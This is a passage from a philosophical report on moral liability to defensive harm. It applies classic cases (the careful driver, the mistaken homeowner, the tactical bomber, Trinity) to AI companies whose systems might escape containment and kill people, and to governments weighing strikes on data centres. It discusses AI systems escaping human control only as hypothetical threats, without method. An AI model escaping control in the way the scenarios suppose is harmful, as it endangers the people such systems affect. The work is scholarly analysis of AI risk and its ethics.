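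Those extra 30 years need a lesser-evil justification, which Bazargan supposes normally requires preventing ten times as much harm as one inflicts. That would mean saving 300 years, but the patient stands to lose only 60. Bazargan therefore proposes discounting the extra harm to her, because it would be unfair for the patient to die at all, and more unfair for him to die while the person responsible for the danger escapes unharmed. For the harm to be justified, her 30 years would have to count as six. He doesn't say how large the discount should be, and this one looks suspiciously convenient.

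Murray (2014), in *Beyond Moral Responsibility and Lesser-Evils*, also finds the lesser-evil reason too weak to justify killing people like the driver. He suggests that what the two people deserve for their past conduct could sometimes break the tie. It is hard to imagine a government choosing its targets on that basis.

Whatever the right discount is, Bazargan's view implies that if the missile kills the developer, her family has a claim to compensation for the part of the harm that exceeded her liability. McMahan also accepts that compensation can be owed. Bazargan objects that people are not normally owed anything for a harm to which they were liable. On Bazargan's view, the developer may also fight back against the missile, assuming that people may resist attacks that infringe their rights, but she may not use force to protect her computers. On McMahan's view, she may do neither when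 killing her is the only way to save the patient.

Bazargan can also explain why numbers matter. Suppose ten careful drivers lose control separately, and each is about to hit the same pedestrian. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to kill all ten to save her, but this is hard to explain if each driver is liable to lethal force. McMahan argues that each death leaves a "residual injustice", since each driver bears more than a fair share of the harm, and that these injustices add up. Bazargan objects that on McMahan's own account a liable person suffers no injustice. On Bazargan's account, what adds up is the harm to each driver beyond what they are liable to bear. Together, the ten drivers would lose 300 more years of life than they are liable to lose, and the same might be true of a night shift of ten engineers.

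But, as with the driver carrying volatile materials, slight responsibility protects a careful developer only when few people are in danger. If the escaped system threatened two patients, her liability would double from half a life to a whole one. Most of the AI dangers that worry governments would threaten many more people than that.

If someone is only slightly responsible for a threat, the defender may also have to use a less harmful method that is less likely to work. Lazar explains this part of McMahan's view with the example of a man who tries to take somebody's vase. The owner could break a bottle over his head, which is certain to stop him, or kick him in the shins, which hurts less but might fail. She may use the bottle if he is culpable, but should try the kick if he is responsible but blameless. Similarly, a government threatened by a careful developer might have to try a cyberattack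 that could fail before it used a missile. But losing a vase is a minor harm. If thousands of people would die should the cyberattack fail, the developer's record of care would be a poor reason to accept a much lower chance of success.

### A company that meets every safety standard

Suppose a large company takes every recommended precaution. It runs every published test, lets outside reviewers look for faults, keeps its new system off the internet and watches it day and night. The system escapes anyway and is about to shut down another country's power grid. The company is not to blame, but it may still be responsible for the threat.

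Burri offers a useful test, though she rejects the theory it was meant to help. An activity is risk-imposing if people may do it only when they observe certain duties of care. Drivers have to slow down in bad weather, for example, while nobody has to take precautions before switching on a light. People are then responsible only for the dangers those duties are meant to guard against. If the noise of a passing car startles a heart patient on his porch and he has a heart attack, the driver is not responsible, because no rule of careful driving is meant to prevent startling people.

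By Burri's test, training the system was risk-imposing, and the company is responsible for the system's escape because containment rules exist to prevent escapes. It would not be responsible if the system did harm in a way nobody had thought to guard against. The company's long list of precautions shows that it was not careless, but also that it knew what it was risking. A company could not avoid responsibility by taking no precautions, because the test depends on the duties it actually had.

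The company's best defence is probably to adapt Quong's argument and say that frontier AI is a practice like driving. None of the philosophers discussed here makes this comparison, and it is weak in several respects.

People in the threatened country may well benefit from AI, just as people without cars benefit from roads. But Quong thinks the benefits of driving are roughly equal for everyone. The owners and staff of an AI company stand to gain far more than a farmer abroad who would die in the same disaster. If Frowe is right, the company also cannot count the benefits that farmer gets from existing AI systems. It has to justify the risk of training a new system by the benefits of that system, which may be little better than the last one.

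Consent is also a problem. Drivers and pedestrians usually live under the same government and can vote to lower a speed limit they think is too high, but people abroad have no vote on how an AI company trains its systems. The company could argue that these people would agree to the risk if asked, as Bazargan says of ambulances. It would then have to explain why they would prefer its system to a safer, slower way of getting the same benefits.

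Whether the risk is mutual depends on who is complaining. A government that pays for equally dangerous training at home is like the pedestrian who drives every other evening, so it has a weak complaint about fairness. But its citizens may have had no say in its program, and many countries have no such program. People in those countries face the risk without imposing one, and McMahan's argument is strongest in their case.

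Finally, societies accept driving with a fair idea of how many people it kills. Burri points out that even familiar risks are hard to measure, because the estimate depends on which cases we count. The chance that a dog will bite someone differs depending on whether we count all dogs, only gentle dogs, or only gentle dogs with experienced owners. With a new kind of AI system there may be no comparable cases to count, so nobody can accept its risks the way people accept the risks of driving.

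These differences weaken Quong's defence, but they do not fully restore McMahan's argument. Burri's conditions are not met either. No generally known rule requires AI developers to absorb whatever harm their systems threaten, and a company in a poor country might have few other ways to catch up with richer ones. There is a strong case for making a careful company give up its computers, because the loss is small compared with the harm to other people and the company could have done something else with its money. The argument for killing its engineers, however, depends on the claim that a slight difference in responsibility can cancel a right to life, and neither McMahan's fairness argument nor Bazargan's discount securely establishes that claim.

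A careful company can also act in advance to meet Frowe's condition. If people may take risks only when they are willing to bear the consequences, the company should have a way to bear them. It could agree to shut the system down at its own expense as soon as there was good evidence of danger, and give foreign governments a way to check that it had done so. Insurance would not be enough, because the company cannot compensate people who have died.

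## The mistaken homeowner and the developer who believes it is doing right

McMahan also describes a blameless person who, unlike the careful driver, attacks an innocent man on purpose. A man's car breaks down at night in a remote area, and he knocks at the nearest house to ask for the phone. He doesn't know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and may be hiding nearby. The homeowner takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The man can save his own life only by killing her.

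Most people think the man may defend himself against the homeowner. Many of them would be less sure that a pedestrian may blow up the careful driver, even though the homeowner has a much better reason for what she does. She thinks she is saving her own life, while the driver only wanted to go to the shops. But the driver took only a small chance of hitting somebody. The homeowner is trying to kill a particular man because she believes he is a murderer who has lost his right not to be stabbed, when in fact he still has that right.

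An AI company can also do harm while honestly believing it is doing right. It might believe its system is safe when it is not. Or it might know its system is dangerous but believe the risk is justified because a more reckless rival would otherwise build such a system first. Philosophers have written about both kinds of mistake, but none of those discussed here considers an AI company that makes either, so this report has to infer verdicts on such a company from the homeowner case and similar ones.

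### Treating someone as if they lacked a right

The causal and responsibility accounts hold both the homeowner and the driver liable, and the culpability account holds neither liable. Quong's moral status account treats them differently. On the full definition, quoted in *Mortal Mistakes* (Christie 2022), a person is liable for an act if two conditions are met. Her evidence must make the act permissible only on the assumption that someone else lacks a certain right, and that other person must in fact have the right and now face a threat, or an apparent threat, to it.

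The homeowner fits this definition. On her evidence, stabbing a visitor would be wrong unless he had lost his right not to be stabbed. Careful driving, by contrast, is permissible on Quong's view even if all pedestrians keep all their rights. Quong says that people who act as if others lack rights go out on a "moral limb". If they are wrong, it is more reasonable for them to bear the harm than for the person they misjudged to bear it, even if they are not to blame for the mistake.

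Liability depends on the evidence a person has, not on what she believes. Suppose the homeowner's evidence wrongly suggested that the visitor was an innocent man whom somebody had drugged and sent to kill her. Quong grants that she would not then be liable for attacking him. She could appeal to the permission to favour her own life, which does not assume that he has lost any right. The visitor might ask why this difference should matter to him, since he is equally innocent in both versions and would be killed in both.

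Christie doubts that the original case proves as much as Quong thinks. Someone who has heard that a murderer is nearby would normally keep the door locked. This homeowner opens it and attacks a man who has shown no weapon, so readers may be holding her liable because she seems rash, even though she is blameless by stipulation. In another of Quong's cases, someone tricks soldiers into attacking civilians they take for terrorists. Quong thinks peacekeepers who know the truth should stop the soldiers, even if they have to kill considerably more soldiers than the civilians they save. Christie replies that most people think it worse to kill civilians than soldiers anyway, and that peacekeepers have a special duty to protect civilians. Neither explanation would count against the staff of an AI company, who are civilians too.

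Otsuka raises a different problem. Quong holds that the driver is not liable because we cannot reasonably demand that people give up careful driving when the risk to others is so small. But we also cannot reasonably demand that people let an apparent murderer kill them, and any of us is very unlikely to be mistaken for one. So by Quong's test, the twin seems never to have had a right against the homeowner's attack, and she should be no more liable than the driver.

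### A company that wrongly thinks its system is safe

Suppose a company spends a year testing a new system. Every test indicates that the system is harmless, and outside reviewers agree. But the system has a hidden fault that, as soon as the company releases it, will shut down hospitals in another country and kill 500 patients.

On the causal account, the people about to release the system are liable because they will violate the patients' rights unless they are stopped. They are probably liable on the responsibility account too, because good test results don't exempt them from liability, just as well-serviced brakes don't exempt the driver. On the culpability account, they are not liable if their confidence was reasonable.

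The developer is not liable on the moral status account either. Releasing a harmless product is permissible whatever rights people have, so the developer was mistaken about what its system would do, not about anyone's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Clark argued in 2026 that this makes the account too narrow, because a mistake about whether an act endangers anyone can also make a person liable.

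In one hypothetical case, a demolition crew has searched a building and is about to blow it up, unaware that a man is trapped in a sealed cellar. A police officer knows he is there but can stop the explosion only by shooting the foreman. Many people would think that the officer should save the trapped man. On Quong's account, the foreman is not liable to defensive harm, so his liability cannot be the reason the officer should shoot him.

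Quong could answer that he already accepts this result for careful drivers, and that a crew that searched the building did what it could to respect the trapped man's rights. But the homeowner could similarly say that she would never have attacked a man she knew to be innocent, and that she acted on the best evidence she had. She and the foreman were both mistaken about who was there, so it is hard to see why only she should lose her right to life.

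Clark also argues that the most plausible reading of "as if" supports Thomson's causal account instead of Quong's. This reading is attractive because blowing up a building with a man inside is how one might treat somebody who had no right to live, whatever the crew believed. But if treating someone this way is enough for liability, the university researchers whose river model unforeseeably drowns a town are also liable, and many people will find that harder to accept than Quong's verdict on the foreman.

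### A company that thinks a worse rival would get there first

Now suppose a company knows that its system is dangerous. It estimates a 10% chance that launching the system will cause a disaster, but it believes that a careless rival is about to launch a system with a 40% chance of causing one. If the rival will give up once the company launches, launching first reduces the danger from 40% to 10%.

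This argument depends on what the rival will do. If the rival launches anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 46%, which is higher than if the company had stayed out. If the rival would never have finished its system, the company has raised the chance of disaster from zero to 10%. The rival can also make the same argument, and if each company launches because it believes the other's system is more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong.

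Suppose the company has excellent evidence that its rival will finish soon and will stop if beaten, but the rival has secretly abandoned its project. The company's system is about to cause a disaster. The company's staff are liable on the causal account. They are also liable on the responsibility account, because they knowingly took a risk that was unjustified given the facts. They are not liable on the culpability account if their evidence was as good as they thought.

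Quong's moral status account also implies that the developers are not liable, for a reason Clark again finds unacceptable. The company thought it had a lesser-evil justification for endangering people, and never assumed that any of them had lost a right. On this account, someone who is mistaken about having such a justification is not liable.

Christie uses a version of the trolley problem to show how far this protection extends. A runaway trolley appears to be heading for five people trapped on the track, and Albert diverts it towards Betty because he hates her. In fact the five were never in danger. Albert ignored the evidence that diverting the trolley would save them, but that evidence still made diverting it permissible, without any assumption that Betty lacked a right. So Albert is not liable, although he is trying to murder her. By the same reasoning, a director who cares only about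 getting rich would escape liability as long as the company's files contained good evidence about a dangerous rival. The culpability account does better here because, under it, both Albert and the director can be liable for their motives.

In some versions of the race argument, the company is more like the homeowner. Suppose it builds a system to disable a rival's laboratory by force because it believes the people there are about to cause a disaster. If the attack will kill them, and would be permissible only if they were liable, the company is treating them as if they had lost their right to life. If those people were actually building a harmless medical system, Quong would hold the company's staff liable, just as he holds the homeowner liable.

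A company might also admit that the launch was wrong but offer the excuse that competition left it no choice. Quong gives an example of much stronger pressure, in which terrorists kidnap a man's son and threaten to torture and kill the son unless the man kills ten innocent officials. Quong thinks the father is liable to defensive harm even if we cannot bring ourselves to blame him. Christie, who defends the culpability account, replies that we probably can blame him, and points out that criminal law does not usually accept duress as a defence to murder. If the father is liable despite that threat, fear of losing a market does not excuse a company from liability.

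A milder excuse might still reduce how much harm the company's staff are liable to. McMahan and Bazargan think it does. Quong disagrees. He compares two muggers who threaten the same violence, one of them under mild pressure from other people, and it seems wrong to him that a victim could proportionately do more harm to one than to the other.

### The tactical bomber

In the case so far, the company is wrong about its rival. If it were right, its staff could appeal to McMahan's claim that justification defeats liability. McMahan applies this claim to the tactical bomber, a pilot who bombs a military site near a neutral country. In his later version, as *The Liability of Justified Attackers* (Steinhoff 2016) summarises it, a crew of five will save 100 innocent people by destroying the target but will also kill five villagers.

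McMahan stipulates that the raid is justified. The villagers still have a right not to be killed, but he distinguishes infringing a right (acting against it with justification) from violating it (acting against it without justification), and the crew only infringe the villagers' rights. McMahan thinks people cannot lose their own protection merely by acting justifiably, so the crew are not liable.

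In his 2005 paper, McMahan concluded that the villagers could still shoot the plane down, because people need not always submit to a justified wrong. The crew could kill the villagers first for the same reason, and outsiders would have to stay neutral. He now takes the stricter view that a man standing in the path of a justifiably diverted trolley may not kill the person diverting it, though he may jam the switch by remote control. Frowe thinks he may not even do that, because the person at the switch is normally morally required to save the larger group, and it cannot also be permissible for the man on the track to prevent this.

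Steinhoff thinks the crew are liable despite their justification, because they start the conflict by threatening villagers who infringe nobody's rights by living in their village. McMahan objects that if the crew were liable, they would have no right to defend themselves. Steinhoff replies that the importance of their mission could still justify their self-defence. He also argues that McMahan cannot give both sides a right of self-defence in the usual sense, which includes a right that others not interfere. If the villagers have such a right, the crew cannot also have a right to stop them.

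Victims of justified harm are usually entitled to compensation, but this does not establish Steinhoff's conclusion, as some philosophers argue it does. A family whose house the state demolishes to build a road is owed compensation, but that does not entitle them to drive off the bulldozers by force. Steinhoff's position on self-defence is stronger. Still, McMahan seems right that it would be strange for the crew to forfeit their right not to be killed by carrying out a rescue that they had good reason to attempt and that was in fact justified.

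Justification helps AI companies less than they might hope, because McMahan thinks it depends on the actual facts rather than the probabilities. Suppose a company's system is about to kill everyone on Earth. Launching it is not justified, even if doing so did reduce the chance of disaster from 40% to 10%, because hardly anything a rival might have done instead could have been much worse. If the system is harmless, the launch may well be justified, but then nobody needs to defend themselves against it.

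The company's staff resemble the bomber crew only if their system will cause a limited disaster and prevent a much larger one. Suppose it will kill 500 people abroad, but a rival's system would otherwise kill 50,000. On McMahan's view, the staff are not liable, so the 500 people's government could not justify killing them on grounds of liability. Blocking the launch without harming the staff might still be permissible, although Frowe would object that this leaves the 50,000 to die. On Steinhoff's view, the staff are liable, but they may defend the launch because so many lives depend on it.

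If the gamble only seems justified, the company is like a bomber crew whose intelligence is false. Their military target is really an empty barn, and bombing it will save nobody. On McMahan's account, the crew are in the same position as the homeowner, because their evidence excuses them but does not justify the raid. On Quong's account they are not liable, because they gave the villagers' rights full weight and thought that saving 100 lives outweighed those rights. The villagers could fire at the plane because they may favour their own lives, but the crew could fire back for the same reason. It is hard to believe that the crew have a better claim to fight back than the homeowner, who mistakenly attacked one man in fear for her life.

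### Losing rights by doing what seems required

The philosophers Lars Christie and Victor Tadros both object to holding people like the homeowner liable. Suppose the escaped murderer kills children, and the homeowner's evidence is that he will kill her child unless she attacks. Parents have a duty to protect their children, so on her evidence she is required to use force, not just allowed to. McMahan's fairness argument treats risk-takers as gamblers who should bear their own losses. But gamblers can decline to bet, and it seems unfair for her to lose her right to life for doing what appeared to be her duty.

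Quong accepts that people can become liable through bad luck. He says we sometimes gamble with other people's rights and may forfeit some of our own by doing so, even if it makes no sense to blame us. Christie finds this metaphor confused, because someone who bets with another person's money is usually to blame and loses nothing of his own if the bet fails. The metaphor works only if the homeowner is staking her own rights, which is what Quong needs to prove. She also cannot easily avoid the bet, since never using force would mean leaving her child undefended.

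Quong can keep his comparison between the two people without the metaphor. Somebody has to bear the harm, and only the homeowner was mistaken about the other person. This is a reason to favour the twin, but a fairly weak one if the homeowner could not have known better and had to act. It justifies breaking her arm more easily than killing her.

A company with strong evidence for the race argument could make the same complaint as the parent. If launching first seemed the only way to prevent a much worse disaster, it would seem a duty rather than an optional gamble. But the company chose to join the race, whereas the homeowner did nothing to bring the twin to her door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who could stun an attacker with a Taser but destroys it, leaving himself only a gun. Killing the attacker then hardly seems necessary in the morally relevant sense. The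 philosopher Jonas Haeg thinks such past choices make defence against a non-culpable attacker harder to justify, but don't always make it wrong. The people an AI company endangers are not attackers at all, so its past choices should count at least as much. If it once refused an agreement under which both companies would have slowed down, it has a weaker claim that it had to launch.

Tadros's *Duty and Liability* offers a way to hold an honest company liable to some losses without calling it a gambler. In his example, a child is drowning in a pond, and a passer-by can save her but would lose a finger. Tadros supposes that he has a duty to save her, though he would not have to give up a foot. If he refuses, others may throw him in so that the child can use his body to climb out. They may do this even if he is unconscious and so has not refused. He is liable to lose the finger, though he has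 not forfeited a right, because he would have a duty to accept that harm if he were awake.

By the same reasoning, an honest company would probably be liable to lose its computers to save 500 patients, just as the river researchers would be to save a town. This applies whether the company wrongly believes that its system is safe or that a rival makes the launch necessary. It does not follow that anyone may kill its engineers, because strangers do not normally have a duty to die for one another.

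A government that attacks the company may be making the homeowner's mistake. Suppose it sends commandos to kill 30 engineers because it has excellent evidence that their system will kill 20 people, but the system is in fact harmless. On the government's evidence, the raid would be permissible only if the engineers were liable, so on Quong's account the commandos are liable and the guards may shoot them. If equally good evidence had been of 20,000 deaths, the government could have justified the raid as the lesser evil instead, and the commandos would not be liable, even though the engineers were just as innocent. On the responsibility account, the commandos are liable in both cases, which is a more natural answer. On the culpability account, they are liable in neither if they and the government were right to trust the evidence.

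## The Trinity test and liability for a small chance of catastrophe

The commandos in the last example had excellent evidence that a disaster was coming. A government worried about a foreign AI program is more likely to have only an estimate, perhaps of a small chance of a very large disaster. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb had a similar worry that the first test, Trinity, held in New Mexico in July 1945, might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone.

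### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The idea came up in 1942, when a small group of physicists was meeting in Berkeley. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalls in Horgan's (2015) *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Edward Teller came in one day and asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air hot enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced.

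Emil Konopinski later did more detailed calculations, and in August 1946 he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report. This was a year after the test, so the report may not match what anyone had worked out beforehand. The three compared the energy that fusion would produce in very hot air with the energy the air would lose. The main loss comes from electrons, which take up heat from the nuclei and give it off as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.

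When the three physicists did not know a quantity, they assumed the most dangerous value. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that nuclei moving fast enough would react whenever they collided. Even on these assumptions, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but heating enough air that much would have taken a far larger bomb than anyone was planning. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

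They did not give a probability. The famous number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with Compton in 1959. Philip Ball writes in Nautilus that, according to Buck, Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. Horgan gives Buck's figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

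Bethe may have exaggerated how certain everyone had been. Time reported that he told a Senate committee, more cautiously, that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller had a motive for saying this, since he wanted to build the hydrogen bomb. But the evidence that Compton set a threshold is weak, and nothing in the 1946 report supports either version of the number.

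If Compton had accepted a three-in-a-million risk, he would have accepted about 7,000 expected deaths, since roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. Hardly any of them knew about the test, let alone consented to it.

The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI system would escape human control. This would at least make companies state what risk they think they are taking. But the calculation would be harder than the one for Trinity. Konopinski and his colleagues could make the most dangerous assumption at every step and still show that the fire would go out, because they understood how hot air loses energy. There is no comparable theory of advanced AI, so making the most dangerous assumption at every step would just mean assuming that the system escapes.

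### A danger that may not exist

The careful driver threatens the pedestrian because his car really is out of control, but nobody knows whether a given AI program will cause a disaster. If Bethe was right, the Trinity test could never have ignited the atmosphere, and a probability of three in a million would have reflected only the physicists' uncertainty. Suppose a saboteur who had heard about Compton's fears could have stopped the test only by killing the people running it. If liability depends on the facts and Bethe was right, those people were not liable to be killed, because the test could not have ignited the atmosphere.

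Perhaps imposing a risk is enough to make someone liable. McMahan's attacker with the unloaded gun threatens nobody but hardly seems innocent. Suppose his intended victim reasonably believes that the gun is loaded and kills him. McMahan considers three descriptions of the killing. The first is that the attacker was not liable, so killing him was unjustified, though the victim has a full excuse. The second is that the attacker was not liable but the victim's reasonable belief justified killing him. McMahan finds this odd because a mistake about the facts normally excuses an act without justifying it. The third is that the attacker was liable because he was culpably trying to commit murder, even though he could not succeed.

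McMahan is drawn to the last description. He imagines that the victim has secretly emptied the attacker's gun, and that while the attacker keeps pulling the trigger, a second attacker aims at the victim from a basement window. The victim can survive only by shooting the first attacker so that his body blocks the window. McMahan thinks this is permissible, though he admits not everyone agrees.

But if a person can be liable without posing a threat, it is hard to say where liability ends. McMahan doubts that the first attacker could escape liability by discovering, just before firing, that his gun was empty. It is then unclear whether someone is liable if he intends to commit a murder next year, or would commit one only in certain circumstances. McMahan says he does not know where to draw a principled line, and that these questions are crucial for preventive defence.

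AI developers are not trying to kill anyone, so we can't hold them liable for attempted murder. A closer comparison is a man who loads one bullet into a revolver with 100 chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger's head and starts to pull the trigger for fun. Surely the stranger may shoot him. It would also be strange if the man's family could claim compensation because the next chamber turned out to be empty.

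Careful drivers, by contrast, impose small risks on pedestrians every day, but nobody may blow up a car that is working properly. If imposing any risk were enough for liability to lethal force, we would all be liable much of the time. The man with the revolver is different because he takes a large risk with someone else's life for no good reason. This suggests that a blameless person can be liable only if harm would actually have followed, while a culpable person can be liable just for imposing the risk.

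One could resist this conclusion by appealing to McMahan's first description. Perhaps the man with the revolver was not liable when the chamber was empty, but his family cannot complain because he caused the stranger's mistake. I find it more natural to say that he was liable, because his game made it reasonable for the stranger to kill him and he knew that the stranger could not check the chamber.

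If that is right, company directors who knowingly take an unjustified 1% risk of killing a million people could be liable even if their system is in fact harmless. If they have persuaded an engineer that the risk is one in a billion, the engineer is less like the man with the revolver and might be liable only if the system really would cause the disaster.

### Counting expected deaths

Suppose an AI program has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people, so the expected number of deaths is 10,000. A missile strike would certainly end the program but would kill 20 people at the data centre. On average, the strike would save 500 people for each person it killed, so the decision may look easy.

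If there were 100 such programs and each was struck, the strikes would on average prevent one disaster and kill 2,000 people. The other 99 programs would have done no harm. On a fact-relative view of liability, the 1,980 people killed in those 99 strikes would not have been liable to be killed, however careless some of them had been. At most, the 20 people killed in the remaining strike would have been liable, and perhaps not all of them, since a few were probably cleaners.

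Nobody would know which strike had prevented the disaster, because all the programs would have been destroyed. A government would have to pay the families of all 2,000 people to be sure of compensating everyone it had wronged.

The strikes might still be justified as a lesser evil if they kill 2,000 people to save a million. But a government that orders one of the strikes cannot honestly justify it by saying that the people in the building are liable, unless it thinks they are culpable and that culpably imposing a risk is enough for liability. If liability requires a real threat, the government can say only that there is a 1% chance that some of them are liable.

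The calculation changes if the strike might start a war. A 1 in 100 chance of a war that would kill ten million people would add 100,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as the strike would prevent. The strike would save lives on average only if the chance of war were less than about 1 in 1,000. If the lives saved have to outnumber the lives lost by ten to one, as Bazargan supposes for the lesser-evil justification, the chance would have to be less than about 1 in 10,000. Probably no government could estimate the probability of war so precisely.

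The government would also be imposing a risk. The people who would die in the war have no more say over the missile strike than over the AI program, and the expected number of deaths from the strike is ten times the number from the program. If the developers are liable simply because they endanger so many people, the ministers who order the strike are liable as well. The ministers could reply that they are trying to prevent a disaster, but a company racing a more reckless rival could say the same.

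### Striking before an attack

The example so far doesn't specify when the disaster would happen. Pre-emptive force stops an attack that is about to happen, as in blocking a raised fist, while preventive force stops one expected later. If an AI system is still months away from being dangerous, destroying the data centre would be preventive.

Many philosophers and lawyers who accept pre-emptive war reject preventive war. *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (Dipert 2006) argues that preventive war is justified in rare cases. Dipert imagines a violent neighbour who has attacked your family before and has sworn to do it again. You learn from a delivery driver that the neighbour now has a mortar or a similar weapon. The police will not help, you have no defence against the weapon, and you do not know when he will use it. Dipert thinks you may attack first,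 even if that means killing him.

People usually insist that an attack be imminent before a defender acts. Dipert argues that this is because we generally learn more by waiting, so a defender who waits is less likely to make a mistake. But if a country knew for certain that another would attack in two years, and delay would lead to more deaths, it would have no reason to wait. On this view, the case for acting early depends on how likely the attack is, how much harm it would do and how dangerous it is to wait.

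Dipert also tries to estimate how certain a government must be before attacking preventively. He ran computer simulations in which two players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Players who struck first when they expected an attack often did better than players who only retaliated, but the total destruction increased once much more than 10% of the preventive attacks were mistaken. Dipert therefore suggests that governments should be right about 90% of the time, though he says the figure depends heavily on the values he put into the model.

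A program with a 1% chance of causing a disaster falls far short of this standard. If a government attacked 100 such programs, 99 of the attacks would be mistaken. Dipert thinks a more serious threat can justify acting on weaker evidence, but he would never allow a preventive war merely because an attack was "somewhat likely".

This is a strong argument against the strike, although a rule based only on probability has odd results. It would allow force to prevent a 95% chance of 100 deaths but not to prevent a 1% chance of a million deaths.

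Dipert's suggestion about allies seems more useful for AI. He says that if a government cannot persuade friendly countries that have their own intelligence services, that is strong evidence that its case isn't good enough. Allies could examine the same technical evidence about an AI program, and if they doubted the danger, the government would have a good reason to wait. The danger would still not be certain if they agreed.

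His historical examples also give reasons for caution. In 1953, President Eisenhower rejected an attack on the Soviet Union, mainly because one strike could not remove the threat permanently. According to Dipert, almost none of Eisenhower's advisers shared his belief that the Soviets could be deterred, and he turned out to be right. Deterrence would work differently with AI, because the threat of harm could dissuade a company from running a system that might cause an accident but could not prevent the accident itself once the system was running.

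### Whether the developer still has a decision to make

Rodin opposes preventive war even when the defender is almost certain of being attacked. In *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, an interview with Gildea, he describes a man having an affair with the wife of a jealous and violent husband. The man sees the husband looking through papers that he knows include a letter revealing the affair. He is nearly certain that the husband will try to kill him after reading it. Rodin thinks the man is not yet permitted to kill the husband, because the husband has done nothing wrong. In his view, people start with equal rights against being attacked, and one person may use force in self-defence only after the other has done something wrongful.

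But Rodin does not think the harm itself has to be close. Suppose someone pulls a lever that sets a machine to kill a person in a year. If the victim will have no other chance to stop it, he may use force now, because the attack has already begun. The husband still has a decision to make, even though he might kill sooner than the machine would.

Rodin does not discuss AI in the interview, but his distinction matters for developers. An army on the border can still go home, and its government must still decide to attack. But once a dangerous AI system is running, it might escape without any further decision. The developers would then be like the person who pulled the lever, provided they had acted wrongly and were sufficiently responsible. Force against them could count as defence against a threat already under way, even if the disaster was months away.

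This applies to fewer AI programs than it might seem. A company that has only bought chips still has to decide to train a system. After that, it may have to decide whether to continue training, connect the system to the internet and release it. Until the company takes a step after which only outside force could prevent disaster, it is more like the husband than the person with the machine. Rodin's machine is also certain to kill, whereas the system in the example has a 99% chance of being harmless.

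The company still differs from the husband in an important way. To predict that the husband will attack, we have to predict that he will become murderous, but to predict an AI disaster, we may only have to predict that the company will carry on with its plans. If so, the company's future decisions are a weaker objection to using force. The disaster is no more likely, though, and a government could easily be right about the company's plans and wrong about the technology.

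Defenders of preventive war might reply to Rodin that a hostile country does something wrong as soon as it intends to attack and starts preparing. Rodin thinks this leads to a paradox, because a government that announces a policy of preventive war also intends to attack and prepares to do so. If intent and preparation are enough to justify force, its enemies may strike first, which would seem to justify its own preparations.

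A policy of bombing foreign AI programs would raise the same problem. A government that plans to bomb an AI company intends to attack, while the company may not intend to attack anybody. The government could reply that it would attack only if the program became dangerous enough. But if a conditional plan to use force can never justify a first strike, governments also can't cite such plans as a reason to attack hostile countries. Rodin's paradox shows that intentions and preparations alone cannot justify preventive force, though it does not show that such force is always wrong.

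### People who do not exist yet

Many victims of an AI disaster might be born after the developers built the system, but this need not affect whether the developers are liable. If a system built today will kill a woman in 2080, it threatens her right not to be killed. That is true even if she owes her existence to the developers because her parents would never have met without the AI industry. Parents also bring their children into existence, and that does not make it permissible for them to kill their children.

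Cases are harder when developers make the future worse without violating anyone's rights. In *In defense of no one* (2025), Bowen and Goodrich imagine that Alma must choose between depleting and conserving the world's resources. If she depletes them, people will live slightly better for the next century. People several centuries later will have lives worth living, but much worse than people would have had if she had conserved the resources. Because her choice affects who is born, these later people would not have existed if she had chosen otherwise, so they cannot complain that she made them worse off.

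Bowen and Goodrich therefore think Alma wrongs nobody. But they suppose that depleting the resources is impermissible, and they think she is liable to some harm to prevent it. If so, a person can be liable without threatening to wrong anyone. Liability is usually taken to require that the person's act would wrong someone. Bowen and Goodrich instead require that the act would be impermissible, all things considered.

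To show that Alma is liable, they ask whether we would owe her compensation for the harm needed to stop her, and they think we would not. They also imagine that we can save the resources only by throwing a bomb that will injure either Alma or an uninvolved woman, Bea, as a side effect. If the injuries would be equally bad, it seems clear that we should let the bomb injure Alma. This would be hard to explain if the two women had the same right against harm.

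These arguments are persuasive about Alma, but she is to blame for what she does. If she had excellent evidence that the resources would last, it would be much less obvious that we owed her nothing, or that she should suffer the injury instead of Bea. So the case gives more support to holding a reckless AI developer liable for harm to future generations than a careful one.

Bowen and Goodrich briefly mention a woman who chooses to cause human extinction as another possible case of liability without wronging anyone. An AI system that caused extinction by killing everyone alive would violate the rights of billions of people, so we would not need to consider future people to find someone who had been wronged. But preventing so many future lives might make the developers liable to even greater harm.

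Adding those lives to the calculation is risky. Suppose that ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A one in a billion chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10,000 future lives, the same as the number of expected deaths in the earlier example. If we treated those losses alike, a government could justify killing 20 engineers to prevent an extinction that almost certainly would not have happened. Bowen and Goodrich do not draw this conclusion. Their requirement is only a necessary condition for liability, and they admit that it is puzzling how to weigh harm to a particular person against a loss that falls on nobody in particular.

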